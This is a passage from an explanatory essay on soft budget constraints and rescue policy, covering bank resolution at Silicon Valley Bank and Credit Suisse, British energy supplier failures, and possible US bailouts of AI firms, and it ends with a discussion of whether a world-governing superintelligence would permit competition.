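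The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador has usually rescued its municipalities. Guo (2025), in *Optimal Transfer Mechanism for Municipal Soft Budget Constraints in Newfoundland*, describes how the province took over municipal debts and stretched out repayments when commodity prices fell, most recently in 2015 and 2016. Municipalities need the province's approval for long-term loans, and the province often guarantees them. In many small communities, provincial grants pay for more than half of current spending. An overseer that has approved a debt, guaranteed it and paid for most of the services at risk will find it hard to refuse a rescue.

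### Spare firms

In the earlier example of Ilya Segal's model, a monopolist would earn 1 by making a free investment, and 2 by refusing to invest and collecting a subsidy. Breaking up the monopoly makes the subsidy uncertain. If the market needs one producer, three firms could supply it, and all three refuse to invest, each has a one-in-three chance of receiving the subsidy. Refusing is then worth two-thirds on average, less than the certain 1 from investing.

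Maskin and Xu put a firm's chance of a subsidy at no more than 1/(*N* − *N*\*), where *N* is the number of firms and *N*\* the number that the market needs. That limit is right when the market is short of one producer, but the chance can be higher when it is short of several. If all ten firms hold back and the market needs six of them, each has a 60 per cent chance of a subsidy, so holding back is worth 1.2, which is more than investing is worth. With these figures, and a subsidy of the same size for each rescued firm, the government can rule out an outcome in which every firm holds back only if there are more than twice as many firms as the market needs.

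The government also has to be willing to let the surplus firms close, and to keep firms uncertain about which of them it will subsidise until they have decided whether to invest. A firm that knows it will be chosen is in the same position as the monopolist.

### Better uses for the money

A bank with a failing project may refuse to continue it because a new project would earn more. Berglof and Roland's model of bank lending, which Maskin and Xu describe, turns on this comparison. When the bank has too little money for both projects, the budget constraint is hard if

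expected return on a new project > return on finishing the bad one.

Finishing the bad project may be profitable in itself, returning, say, 1.4 for 1 more unit of capital. If a good new project returns 1.8 and a bad one returns nothing, the bank will prefer funding a new project to finishing the old one when more than 78 per cent of applicants are good. Maskin and Xu suggest that this may explain why soft budget constraints are less common in advanced market economies than in countries leaving central planning, where people were still learning to run businesses.

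In the workshop example, this reasoning implies that managers' expectations can be self-fulfilling. Rescuing a poor workshop is worth 0.6 to the caring overseer. If managers expect closure, only those with good projects apply, so a new workshop is worth 0.8 and the overseer prefers to close the poor one. If managers expect rescue, 40 per cent of applicants have poor projects and a new workshop is worth only 0.32 on average, so the overseer prefers the rescue. This is an inference from the invented figures, but it suggests that an overseer with limited funds might need to change expectations convincingly only once, after which its own interests would keep the budget constraint hard.

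The comparison no longer matters if the overseer has money for both projects. But more money does not always make a bank more lenient. In the Berglof and Roland model where banks seek subsidies, the government covers only what a bank cannot pay. A bank that starts with enough reserves would have to pay for any rescue itself, so it closes its bad projects.

### A delegate who cares less

A caring overseer could hand the rescue decision to someone like the lender in the earlier example, who counted only money and closed the poor workshop. Managers with poor projects would then not apply, and average welfare, judged by the overseer's own values, would rise from 0.32 to 0.48.

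The economist Kenneth Rogoff made a similar proposal for monetary policy in 1985. A government is tempted to allow surprise inflation because it briefly raises employment, but people come to expect the inflation, and then it brings no extra jobs. Rogoff showed that the public can be better off with a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. He also showed that this banker should still care about employment, because one who cared only about inflation would do too little to soften a sudden shock to the economy.

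The same holds for workshops. Suppose that the slow but valuable workshop mentioned earlier, with total benefits of 2.5, would return 0.9, give the manager 0.3 and give everyone else 1.3. A delegate who counts only money closes both this workshop and the poor one, because both return 0.9. A delegate who gives everyone's welfare a weight of 0.3 closes the poor workshop, where rescue requires a weight of one third, but completes the valuable one, where it requires only one sixth. The best delegate therefore cares about welfare, but somewhat less than the overseer does.

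Delegation fails if the overseer can overrule the delegate after a loss, because the overseer will then want to. The delegate needs a fixed term, a separate budget, or some other protection that is hard to remove quickly. Even an independent delegate will refinance a project when doing so is financially profitable, as with the one that would return 1.4 for a second unit of capital. Maskin and Xu describe a proposal by Faure-Grimaud and Rochet to raise banks' capital requirements, which makes lending more expensive. If each unit lent costs the bank 1.5, refinancing for a return of 1.4 would lose money.

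Faure-Grimaud and Rochet also recommend putting outsiders in charge of banks in countries leaving central planning. Existing managers know their borrowers and can recover more from them after a rescue, which makes rescue tempting. A newcomer would recover less and so would have more reason to refuse a rescue. Klaus Schmidt similarly argues that selling a firm helps the government refuse subsidies because the government then knows less about the firm's costs.

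The delegate's job security can distort the decision whether to rescue a firm. Maskin and Xu report work by Aghion, Bolton and Fries on rescues of insolvent banks. If bank managers lose their posts when their banks need help, they may hide their losses by renewing bad loans, so the firms that took those loans are rescued after all. If the managers keep their posts, they close too many firms and exaggerate how much help their banks need. Aghion, Bolton and Fries suggest that the government should buy the bad loans at prices that vary with the quantity offered, so that healthier banks have no reason to overstate their losses.

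### Rescue by lot

An overseer may also leave rescue partly to chance, a policy Freixas has recommended for central banks under the name "creative ambiguity". The manager of the poor workshop applies only if her chance of rescue is above 40 per cent, so rescuing 35 per cent of failures at random would deter her. It would also save about a third of the competitors that failed through bad luck.

Actual rates of rescue can be much higher. Maskin and Xu cite a sample of 104 failing banks collected by Goodhart and Schoenmaker, in which the authorities rescued 73 and closed 31. How low the chance of rescue must be to deter a reckless banker depends on what the banker stands to gain and lose, but a 70 per cent chance would not deter the workshop manager.

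A lottery does not solve the commitment problem, because the overseer will want to draw again when a workshop loses. Somebody else has to run the lottery and carry out its result. Keeping the policy vague does not work either, because managers will judge their chances of rescue from how often the overseer has paid.

### Rescue by fixed rule

A fixed rule can allow some rescues and forbid others. In the best-known example, from 1873, the English journalist Walter Bagehot recommended that a central bank lend to solvent banks that are short of cash but not to insolvent ones. If the central bank followed the rule, a banker could expect help in a panic but not after making bad loans. Maskin and Xu note Goodhart's objection that in most cases nobody can tell in time whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash. People can then dispute whether the rule allows a rescue when the central bank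 has to decide.

Theorists have recently tried to write rules that need less information. Guo (2025), in *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints*, considers a government that oversees many towns without knowing how needy each one is. The government gives each town a grant in advance and sets a cap on any later rescue. At the end of the year, it sees an imperfect estimate of the town's deficit and pays the smallest of three amounts: the prescribed payment for a deficit of that size, the town's cap, or the estimated deficit itself.

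The best cap balances the cost of rescue against its use in sorting towns by need. If the first unit of rescue costs the government α and each further unit costs κ more than the last, the cap is

(*v* − α)/κ,

but never below zero or above a legal maximum. Here *v* = γω*h*/λ. The cost of a unit of grant is γ, while ω and λ are the values that a town places on a unit of rescue and a unit of grant. The last term, *h*, is the density of towns at a given level of need, divided by the share of towns that are needier still.

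With invented values, let α be 1, κ be 0.5 and the legal maximum 1.5. A town with *v* = 0.8 gets no rescue, one with *v* = 1.2 can get up to 0.4, and one with *v* = 2 reaches the maximum. If α were 2, no town would qualify. In general, refusing everyone is the best policy when the cost of the first unit of rescue is at least as great as the largest *v*:

α ≥ largest value of γω*h*/λ.

This assumes that the government will keep to its rule. If it instead decides on rescues at the end of the year, it pays more to towns with larger deficits. A town that received a larger grant in advance then has a smaller deficit and gets a smaller rescue, so it values the grant less. If this lowers λ from 1 to 0.8, the largest *v* rises from 2 to 2.5, and an α of 2 no longer justifies refusing everyone. The condition for a hard budget constraint is therefore harder to meet when the government cannot bind itself.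 Towns also put less effort into collecting their own taxes, because part of what they collect only reduces their rescue.

Both of Guo's papers are theoretical, and neither tests the rule on real towns. In the general model, a town that qualifies for rescue should receive no advance grant, which fits Newfoundland badly because the province's small communities depend heavily on such grants. The formula is more useful for showing which costs and values matter than as a rule for a government to adopt now.

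The Newfoundland paper also finds that a hard budget constraint becomes credible if the province gives enough weight to the future. To illustrate such a threshold with the workshops, suppose one potential project comes up each year, and a single rescue would convince all later managers that rescue is certain. Refusing today lowers welfare by 0.6. If managers believe the overseer will refuse, welfare is 0.48 a year instead of 0.32, a gain of 0.16. If the overseer values each year's welfare at δ times the previous year's, the future gains are worth 0.16 × δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 0.6 when δ is above about 0.79. An overseer that patient could keep a reputation for refusing, provided that managers learn of every rescue and conclude from it that rescue is certain.

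### The case against hard budget constraints

Dewatripont and Maskin use an extended version of their model to warn that hard budget constraints may deter slow but good projects. In it, capable managers can choose between a quick project with a modest profit and a slow one with a large profit, while poor managers have only slow, unprofitable projects.

Suppose the quick project earns 0.3 after costs, the slow good one earns 0.8, and the poor one loses 0.6. If small banks refuse all second loans, capable managers choose quick projects and poor managers stay away. With 60 per cent of managers capable, the average profit is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Large banks that finish every project would earn 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In this example, hard budget constraints are better only if fewer than about 55 per cent of managers are capable.

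An economy can get stuck with the worse arrangement. When banks are small, capable managers avoid slow projects, so only poor managers want long-term finance, and banks profit by staying small. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might explain why American and British firms seemed more concerned with short-term profit than German and Japanese ones, which relied more on long relationships with banks. They called the model highly stylised and noted research finding that German firms depended on their banks less than commonly supposed.

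Competition between regions wastes money in a different way. The road in the earlier example was worth 1.7 to the region that built it but only 1.2 to the country, because the other 0.5 came from investment that the neighbouring region lost. With a fixed budget, a regional government would give up school spending worth 1.6 to build that road, and the country would lose 0.4. The neighbouring region would do the same, and both may end up with no more investors than before.

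Spare firms are also expensive. If a market needs six producers and the government supports thirteen so that none can count on a subsidy, seven factories sit idle. The government has to compare the cost of those factories with the subsidies it avoids.

Central planners may have used shortages to discipline managers. In a model by Yingyi Qian, the state keeps the prices of some goods so low that they run out. A manager who gets a second loan then cannot buy materials with it, so poor projects are less attractive. Consumers face the shortages too, but they could still gain overall because fewer poor projects compete with them for goods.

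Creditors can also impose too much financial discipline on a firm. Hart and Moore studied long-term debt owed to so many creditors that nobody can renegotiate it. If a firm has too little of this debt, its managers borrow for wasteful investments, but if it has too much, they cannot raise money for good ones.

Some unprofitable projects may be worth finishing even when the overseer can refuse to rescue them. Bai and Wang describe a centre that pays an agent to screen projects but cannot see how hard she works. If she has to complete a few projects that will lose money, her pay falls. This pay cut hurts her more if she has neglected the screening, because poor results have already lowered her pay. The requirement therefore encourages her to screen carefully. An observer who saw only the completed bad projects might wrongly conclude that the centre could not commit to stopping them.

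Closures also hurt people who had no part in the firm's decisions. Schmidt and Schnitzer find that immediate privatisation gives managers a strong reason to reorganise, but the resulting bankruptcies and job losses do great social harm. The best policy depends on which effect is larger and on whether the government can protect workers without saving the firm.

| Device | Why the rescue does not happen | Main cost | What it presupposes |
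|---|---|---|---|
| Several lenders | The new lender cannot rely on the original one's supervision | Slow, good projects stop too | No one able and willing to supply all the capital |
| Funders with conflicting information | They cannot agree on how to finish the project | Good projects that need more money may fail | Funders who do not share information or interests |
| Competing regions | Attracting investors is worth more than a rescue | Too much spending on infrastructure | Mobile investors, limited regional budgets and no rescue from above |
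| Spare firms | No firm can count on being the one saved | Excess capacity | Replaceable firms and an overseer willing to close the surplus |
| Better new projects | The money earns more elsewhere | Some profitable rescues do not happen | Limited funds and enough good applicants |
| A less caring delegate | The delegate gains less from the rescue | Some projects with wide benefits close | A delegate whom the overseer cannot overrule |
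| A lottery | The draw goes against the competitor | Some worthwhile competitors close by chance | Someone else to carry out the result |
| A fixed rule | The rule sets a cap or forbids payment | Mistakes when need is hard to judge | Reliable information and a rule that is hard to change, or a patient overseer |

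## Letting organisations fail while protecting people

The caring overseer in the workshop example rescued the poor workshop partly because closure would have hurt its workers and suppliers, and partly because the machines would have sold for so little. It could deal with both problems in advance by making sure that workers would have an income while they looked for other jobs, and that the machines were ones another factory would buy. The overseer could then let the workshop close and still look after the people who depended on it.

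Most ways of preventing rescues require an overseer that is short of money or a delegate who cares less than the overseer does. Protecting people directly requires neither, so it is probably the most promising approach for a rich, kind overseer.

### The workshop with its workers protected

In the original example, rescuing the poor workshop was worth 0.6 to the caring overseer and closing it was worth 0. Suppose good unemployment insurance and help for suppliers cut the external effect from 0.4 to 0. Rescue is now worth 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, which is still better than closure because the overseer counts the manager too.

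Suppose the overseer changes nothing for the workers but requires standard machines, which raises the resale value from 0.2 to 0.5. Closure is then worth 0.3, but rescue is still worth 0.6. Closure is better than rescue only if the overseer makes both changes.

| What the overseer has arranged | Rescue | Closure | Manager's result if closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Protection for workers and suppliers | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
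| Machines that resell for 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Both, and a payment of 0.3 to the manager | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

This calculation applies Kornai, Maskin and Roland's formula to invented figures and is not in their review. It also leaves out the cost of protection. A caring overseer counts taxpayers too, so if the scheme only moved 0.4 from them to the workers, rescue would still be better by 0.3. The scheme has to prevent a real loss, such as months of idleness or an eviction, at low cost. With both changes, closure remains better only if protecting everyone costs less than 0.1 per closed workshop. Money already spent on running a job centre does not count, because it is sunk by the time the overseer decides.

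The manager still loses 0.2 when her workshop closes, so the threat of closure still deters her. In the last row, the overseer protects her as well by paying her 0.3 if it closes. The money comes from other people, so closure is still worth 0.3 in total and the threat to close remains credible. But she now gains 0.1 from a closed project and 0.3 from a rescued one, so she applies whether she expects closure or rescue. Each poor project then loses 0.7, which is the unit of capital plus the damage to her career, minus what the machines sell for. If 40 per cent of potential projects are poor, welfare per potential project falls from 0.48 to 0.20.

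A smaller payment does less harm. If the overseer gives her 0.1, she still loses 0.1 on closure, but a 25 per cent chance of rescue is now enough to make her apply, compared with 40 per cent without the payment. The more an overseer compensates failed managers, the more certain managers with poor projects must be of closure to be deterred from applying. The overseer can still give a manager the same basic protection as everyone else, as long as running a workshop on a poor project leaves her worse off than never having applied.

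### How a bank can fail over a weekend

Banking regulators have tried this approach on a large scale. In September 2008 the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and the panic that followed spread round the world. A day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to 85 billion dollars to the insurer AIG. Governments concluded that they had been choosing between chaos and rescue, and wrote laws to give themselves a third course, called *resolution*. The United States passed its law in 2010, international standards followed in 2011, and the European Union adopted its rules in 2014. The procedure varies, but it usually goes roughly like this:

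1. While the bank is healthy, it prepares a plan for separating its parts. It also issues bonds whose holders accept that they may have to bear losses.
2. When the bank is failing, the authority takes control, preferably on a Friday evening.
3. The authority imposes the losses in a fixed order, starting with shareholders and going on to bondholders.
4. It sells the deposits and sound loans to another bank, moves them to a temporary "bridge bank", or keeps the bank open with the bondholders as its new owners.
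5. On Monday morning customers use their accounts as before.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, financed by 85 of deposits, 10 of bonds and 5 from shareholders. Its assets then fall to 92. The shareholders lose their 5 and the bondholders lose 3. The authority turns the remaining 7 of bonds into shares, so the bank now has 92 of assets, financed by 85 of deposits and 7 of capital. Depositors have lost nothing and no outsider has paid. This is a *bail-in*, and it keeps the budget constraint hard for shareholders and bondholders even though the bank survives.

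Resolution makes much the same two changes as in the workshop example. Continuing service shrinks the external effect, and preparing the parts for sale raises their resale value. Regulators also try to make failure rarer by limiting how much banks borrow, with stricter limits for the largest. Economic theory gives some support for this. Zaretski cites a 2016 model by Chari and Kehoe in which a government that cannot commit itself will make wasteful bailouts, and should therefore limit firms' debt relative to their value and tax their size.

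### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of American technology start-ups and had put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of 1.8 billion dollars on bond sales. Customers withdrew 42 billion dollars the next day, and on 10 March Californian regulators closed the bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, covered up to 250,000 dollars per depositor. The bank had about 175 billion dollars of deposits, roughly nine-tenths of which was uninsured.

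On the Friday, the FDIC told uninsured depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and a claim on the proceeds from selling the bank's assets. By Sunday it had not found an acceptable buyer. That evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all depositors would get all their money, as would those at Signature Bank in New York, which had also failed. The law normally requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, but allows an exception for a threat to the whole financial system if the Federal Reserve and the Treasury agree.

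The shareholders, whose shares had been worth about 16 billion dollars on 8 March, got no such protection, and neither did investors holding some 3.3 billion dollars of the parent company's bonds. The senior managers lost their jobs. Two weeks later First Citizens, a bank in North Carolina, bought 72 billion dollars of the failed bank's assets at a discount of 16.5 billion. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that covering the uninsured deposits at the two banks had cost 16.3 billion dollars, which it charged to other banks.

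Making the surviving organisations pay weakens effort, as it did in the contest between the two factories. But it does so much less than rescuing the loser would, because the owners of the failed organisation still get nothing. A levy of 5 on the winning factory would have cut effort only from 5 to 4.5.

The depositors are harder to classify. Most were companies, and many needed the money for wages that week. But the ten largest accounts held a total of $13.3 billion, and officials had no quick way to protect the wages without also paying those depositors in full. In terms of the workshop example, nobody had protected the workers before the closure, so the external effect remained when the overseer had to decide. The FDIC drew a similar lesson in May 2023 when it recommended higher insurance limits for the accounts businesses use for payments. With such insurance, officials could have let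 the holders of very large balances take a loss while ensuring that workers were paid.

### Credit Suisse

Nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, its largest domestic rival. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse that would have let them impose losses on more than 50 billion francs of bonds designed for that purpose, but they did not use it. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of the largest economies, later concluded that the plan had been workable.

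UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders 3 billion francs. The Swiss National Bank offered the two banks up to 200 billion francs of additional loans, half of them with a government guarantee, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion of UBS's losses on certain assets. Depositors and most bondholders lost nothing. UBS gave up the guarantees in August 2023 without calling on them, so they cost taxpayers nothing, though taxpayers had carried the risk.

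Holders of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds lost their whole investment. These bonds pay more interest than ordinary bonds because the bank can write them off in a crisis. DLA Piper's *Swiss Court Strikes Down AT1 Bond Write-Off* (2025) describes how the Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered a complete write-off of about 16.5 billion francs of these bonds, using a power that the government had just created by emergency ordinance. Shareholders would normally lose their whole investment before bondholders lost anything, but here they kept 3 billion francs.

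In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked the order. According to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025), the court found that Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements in March 2023, so the contractual trigger for a write-off had not occurred. It also held that the part of the ordinance FINMA had relied on was unconstitutional. FINMA said it would appeal, and in a statement quoted by WealthBriefing it defended the write-off as part of a package that had needed extraordinary state support.

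The ruling does not give the bondholders their money back. Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) notes that it was still unclear when anyone would receive compensation or who would pay it. According to IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026), investors had sent the Swiss government at least nine notices of dispute under investment treaties. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court refused three of them access to the regulator's exchanges with UBS. If the state ends up compensating the bondholders, the rescue will have grown years after the event. An overseer that wants creditors to expect losses therefore needs rules that will survive a court case, and such rules are difficult to write over the weekend of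 the failure.

### What investors and depositors now expect

Bond prices can indicate whether investors expect a rescue. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of becoming insolvent in a year, and its bondholders would then lose half their money. They should want about 1 percentage point of extra interest for the risk. If they think a rescue is 60 per cent likely, 0.4 percentage points is enough. So when a bank pays less interest than its risk seems to warrant, its lenders may be expecting the state to rescue it.

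Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu used this method on the largest American banks in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*. For a given risk of insolvency, these banks paid considerably more to borrow after Lehman's failure than before it, which implies that lenders thought a bailout had become much less likely. The result depends on measuring the risk of insolvency correctly, since a bank that is riskier than it looks also pays more. In a 2021 evaluation, the Financial Stability Board found that large banks' borrowing advantage had shrunk since the crisis but had not disappeared. Both studies were done before the events of March 2023.

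But in the week of the failures, smaller American banks lost more than 100 billion dollars of deposits while the 25 largest gained deposits. People may have thought the large banks were sounder, or that the government would never let them fail. A few days later the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, told bankers that similar protection could be warranted if smaller banks suffered runs. That gave depositors who heard it some reason to worry less about where they kept their money.

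The reforms had a real success at Silicon Valley Bank, where the shareholders and senior managers who had chosen its bond investments lost heavily, as the rules intended. But in both countries, authorities under pressure took only days to exceed their written limits on whom they would protect. This mainly benefited large depositors and ordinary bondholders, who might otherwise watch a bank's risks and withdraw their money in time. The budget constraint seems to have hardened more for banks' owners and managers than for their lenders.

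The rules have since changed in both directions. A British law of 2025 lets the Bank of England recapitalise a small failing bank with money raised from the banking industry, which makes it easier to sell the bank or keep its services going. Britain also raised its deposit insurance limit from £85,000 to £120,000 in December 2025. EU negotiators agreed in June 2025 to make resolution available to more medium-sized banks, partly with money from deposit insurance funds. JURIST reports that the Swiss government published rules in October 2025 that put AT1 holders ahead of shareholders. But UBS is now nearly twice as large as Switzerland's yearly output, and no other Swiss bank could take it over as it took over Credit Suisse.

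### Energy suppliers in Britain

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, oversees competition between companies that sell gas and electricity to households. When wholesale prices jumped in 2021, many suppliers were paying more for energy than a legal price cap allowed them to charge, and nearly thirty failed within a year. Ofgem let them fail and moved about 2.4 million of their customers to other suppliers, which honoured the customers' advance payments, and nobody's heating went off. Bulb, with some 1.6 million customers, was too large to hand over at once, so the government lent it money and put it under an administrator until a rival, Octopus, took over the business.

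This is close to the recommendation in the reworked example, since the companies disappeared and their customers kept the service. But the National Audit Office estimated that the failures other than Bulb's would add 2.7 billion pounds to customers' bills, or more than 1,100 pounds for each customer moved to a new supplier. Much of this paid for energy that those suppliers had to buy at crisis prices.

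Owners had also faced too little risk. Ofgem had let companies enter the market with hardly any money of their own, and many used their customers' advance payments to finance the business. The owners made a profit if prices stayed low, and could walk away losing little if prices rose. Their position was much like that of the manager with the payment of 0.3, whom even certain closure did not deter. Ofgem has since required suppliers to hold a minimum amount of capital.

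### Whether Washington would rescue an AI company

No resolution law of this kind covers AI developers, so people have had to judge from what officials say and do whether the American government would rescue one. The question became public in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). According to Storyboard18, she explained that a federal guarantee could lower borrowing costs and let the company take on more debt against its equity.

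Suppose a data centre costs 10 billion dollars and lenders will lend 70 per cent of that, so the owners have to risk 3 billion of their own. If a government guarantee persuades lenders to lend 90 per cent, the owners risk only 1 billion and lose less if nobody wants the computing power. The guarantee therefore softens the budget constraint before any loss occurs, even if the government never has to pay.

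Friar soon withdrew the suggestion and said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that there would be no federal bailout and that if one company failed, others would take its place. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cited unnamed officials as saying that the idea was not under consideration.

Sacks's argument relies on other firms being able to replace one that fails. It is a good argument for a single company, but it is weaker if several get into trouble at once, as with banks that take the same risks. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, raised a different doubt. He argued that if officials believe winning an AI race against China is a matter of survival, bailouts "seem like the natural endpoint". Officials who believe this would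 assign a very large value to the external effect in the rescue formula.

Officials have since repeated parts of the refusal. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability for the harm they cause (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). In October he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a systemic risk to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). That was a forecast that no rescue would be needed, and investors can infer little from it about what the Treasury would do if he were wrong.

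In an interview summarised by Eastmoney's *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火* (2026), Kevin Hassett, another White House economic adviser, argued that companies with plenty of cash could buy or finance one that got into trouble, since they already held its shares and debt. This suggests that private money would be enough. In the workshop example, that support would keep the resale value high. But those holdings would lose value in a general slump. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals in which AI companies and their suppliers had financed one another, with about 300 billion dollars of equity and 650 billion of debt. If the buyers are in trouble too and the resale value falls from 0.5 back to 0.2, closing the workshop is worth 0 and rescuing it is worth 0.2, even with every worker protected.

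Donald Trump has been less firm than his officials. In June 2026 he hinted that he favoured public stakes in AI companies, while Sacks, who had left office, warned against them (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Buying a stake in a healthy company is not a rescue, but a government that owns part of an AI company would lose money by letting it close. In Mongolia, managers were much more likely to expect help when the central government held shares in their enterprises.

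A harder test came in November 2026, when lenders were nervous about CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power for AI. UA.News, citing CNBC, reported in *Дохідність облігацій CoreWeave перевищила 16%* that the yield on some of the company's bonds had passed 16 per cent. Lenders sure of a rescue would not have demanded so much, so the officials' refusals may have had some effect on this market. Or lenders may have thought CoreWeave too small for the government to save.

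In the same month, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia over a personal scandal that had raised questions about export violations and national security. Nvidia lost about $1.5 trillion of market value in less than two weeks. Trump then pressed the board to take Huang back, and it did. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that the shares regained $952 billion the following Monday, and quotes an Axios reporter who called the intervention "a de facto bailout of the AI industry". It also reports that Trump made up to $15 million that day on his own shares.

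Unlike in a bailout, the government spent no public money and Nvidia was not failing. But the case is more worrying than a bailout in one respect, because the president protected the person in charge. A caring overseer can protect workers and customers without weakening discipline, as long as the people in charge still lose when they fail. Executives at other AI companies could reasonably conclude that the president will step in when share prices fall far enough.

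Help can also take less visible forms, which the law professor Cheryl Block calls covert bailouts. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer include among these a bill to speed up permits for data centres and a White House request on 12 November that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Their article attacks the policy, and easier permits would help sound companies as much as failing ones. The liability request is stronger evidence of a covert bailout, because it came only two months after Bessent told Congress that liability was the best safeguard.

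Some members of Congress have proposed deciding before an AI crash to help people rather than companies. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft resolution by House Democrats, not yet introduced in late October 2026, under which Congress would refuse extra money or exceptional regulatory help to companies ruined by an AI crash and would support "all harmed Americans instead". Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, likewise urges policymakers to prepare before the market collapses. Experience with Silicon Valley Bank suggests that a resolution alone would not hold for long. Its sponsors would also need working insurance for the people a crash would hurt and financially sound buyers for the data centres.

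## Would a superintelligence that cares about everyone still want to rescue?

Governments decide on rescues with limited information and limited budgets, and they answer to voters. A superintelligence that governed the world might know far more and have far more to spend, and it would have no election to win. It could compare rescue with closure as the ministry did in the workshop example, but it would use different values. Several writers have discussed whether a single power governing the world should leave room for competition, but none of them asks whether it would rescue the losers. Applying their arguments to rescue is therefore an inference, and so is applying the workshop figures to a superintelligence.

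### Whether a single power should allow competition

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wants such a power because competition can leave all the competitors worse off. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he describes a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each would earn 1,000 dollars a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm a dollar a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs 300 dollars a month. If every farm runs one, each earns 700 dollars, but a farm that switches its filter off earns 999. The others then switch theirs off too, and the lake is soon as dirty as before.

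Alexander calls this kind of trap Moloch. He fears that competition will eventually force people to give up everything they value, and he hopes that a superintelligence with human values will take charge of the universe first. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi similarly worries that competition could push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He writes that a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could prevent this.

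One of Alexander's examples is subsidies to companies. He argues that hardly anyone defends them in principle, but politicians who compete for office need donations from the companies that receive them. A superintelligence would need no donations, so it would not have this motive for rescue. But the caring overseer in the workshop example had no donors either, and it rescued the workshop because closing it would hurt people.

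The economist Robin Hanson replied to Alexander in *Earth: A Status Report*. He credits competition with most of what has gone right in the history of life, and calls competition at the largest scale "our only robust solution to system rot and suicide". In *Will World Government Rot?* he explains rot using the example of large software programs. As programmers add features, a program's parts come to depend on one another, and each further change takes more work, until somebody throws the program away and writes a new one. Hanson thinks firms, legal systems and empires age similarly, while industries with many firms keep improving because new firms replace old ones.

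Competition inside a singleton would not satisfy Hanson, because he is concerned with the outermost system. Under a world government, furniture factories could replace one another for centuries without anything being able to replace the government itself. But his evidence comes from human institutions and software, and it may not apply to a machine that can redesign itself. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large bureaucracy.

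Hanson also sees a danger in a world government that works well. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he suggests that weak government may be one reason societies have competed so much, and that competition kept their cultures from drifting into dysfunction. *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a government that aims to preserve itself and please its residents. It could prevent any rival from arising while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. A singleton that rescued every loser might well please its residents, though Hanson doesn't mention rescue.

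Others would combine a single power with competition beneath it. A speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* imagines a coordinating body above small states "locked in fierce competition", preferably economic, cultural and athletic. Bostrom adds that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants, keep the best and discard the rest. The discarded variants also lose a competition, but nobody would want to rescue them unless they had a welfare of their own.

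### Lange's planning board and Hayek's replies

Economists argued about competition under a single authority long before anyone proposed a superintelligence. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange published a plan for running socialist industry through prices. It worked roughly like this:

1. People choose their own jobs and spend their incomes as they like. Markets set wages and the prices of consumer goods.
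2. A Central Planning Board publishes the prices of everything that firms buy from one another, such as timber and machines.
3. Managers take these prices as given. They produce as cheaply as they can, and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for.
4. If a good runs short, the board raises its price. If there is too much of it, the board lowers the price.

Friedrich Hayek answered Lange and H. D. Dickinson, an English economist with a similar plan, in *Socialist Calculation* (1940, later reprinted in his book *Individualism and Economic Order*). He agreed that trial and error could find the right prices if conditions stayed the same, but thought that in practice conditions always change.

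In an invented example, the board prices timber at 80 when the price that would balance supply and demand is 100, leaving a shortage of 40 loads. Each quarter the board corrects half of its error, so the price rises to 90, then 95, then 97.5, and the shortage shrinks toward zero. But if the balancing price also rises by 10 each quarter, the board's price stays 20 below it and the shortage stays at 40.

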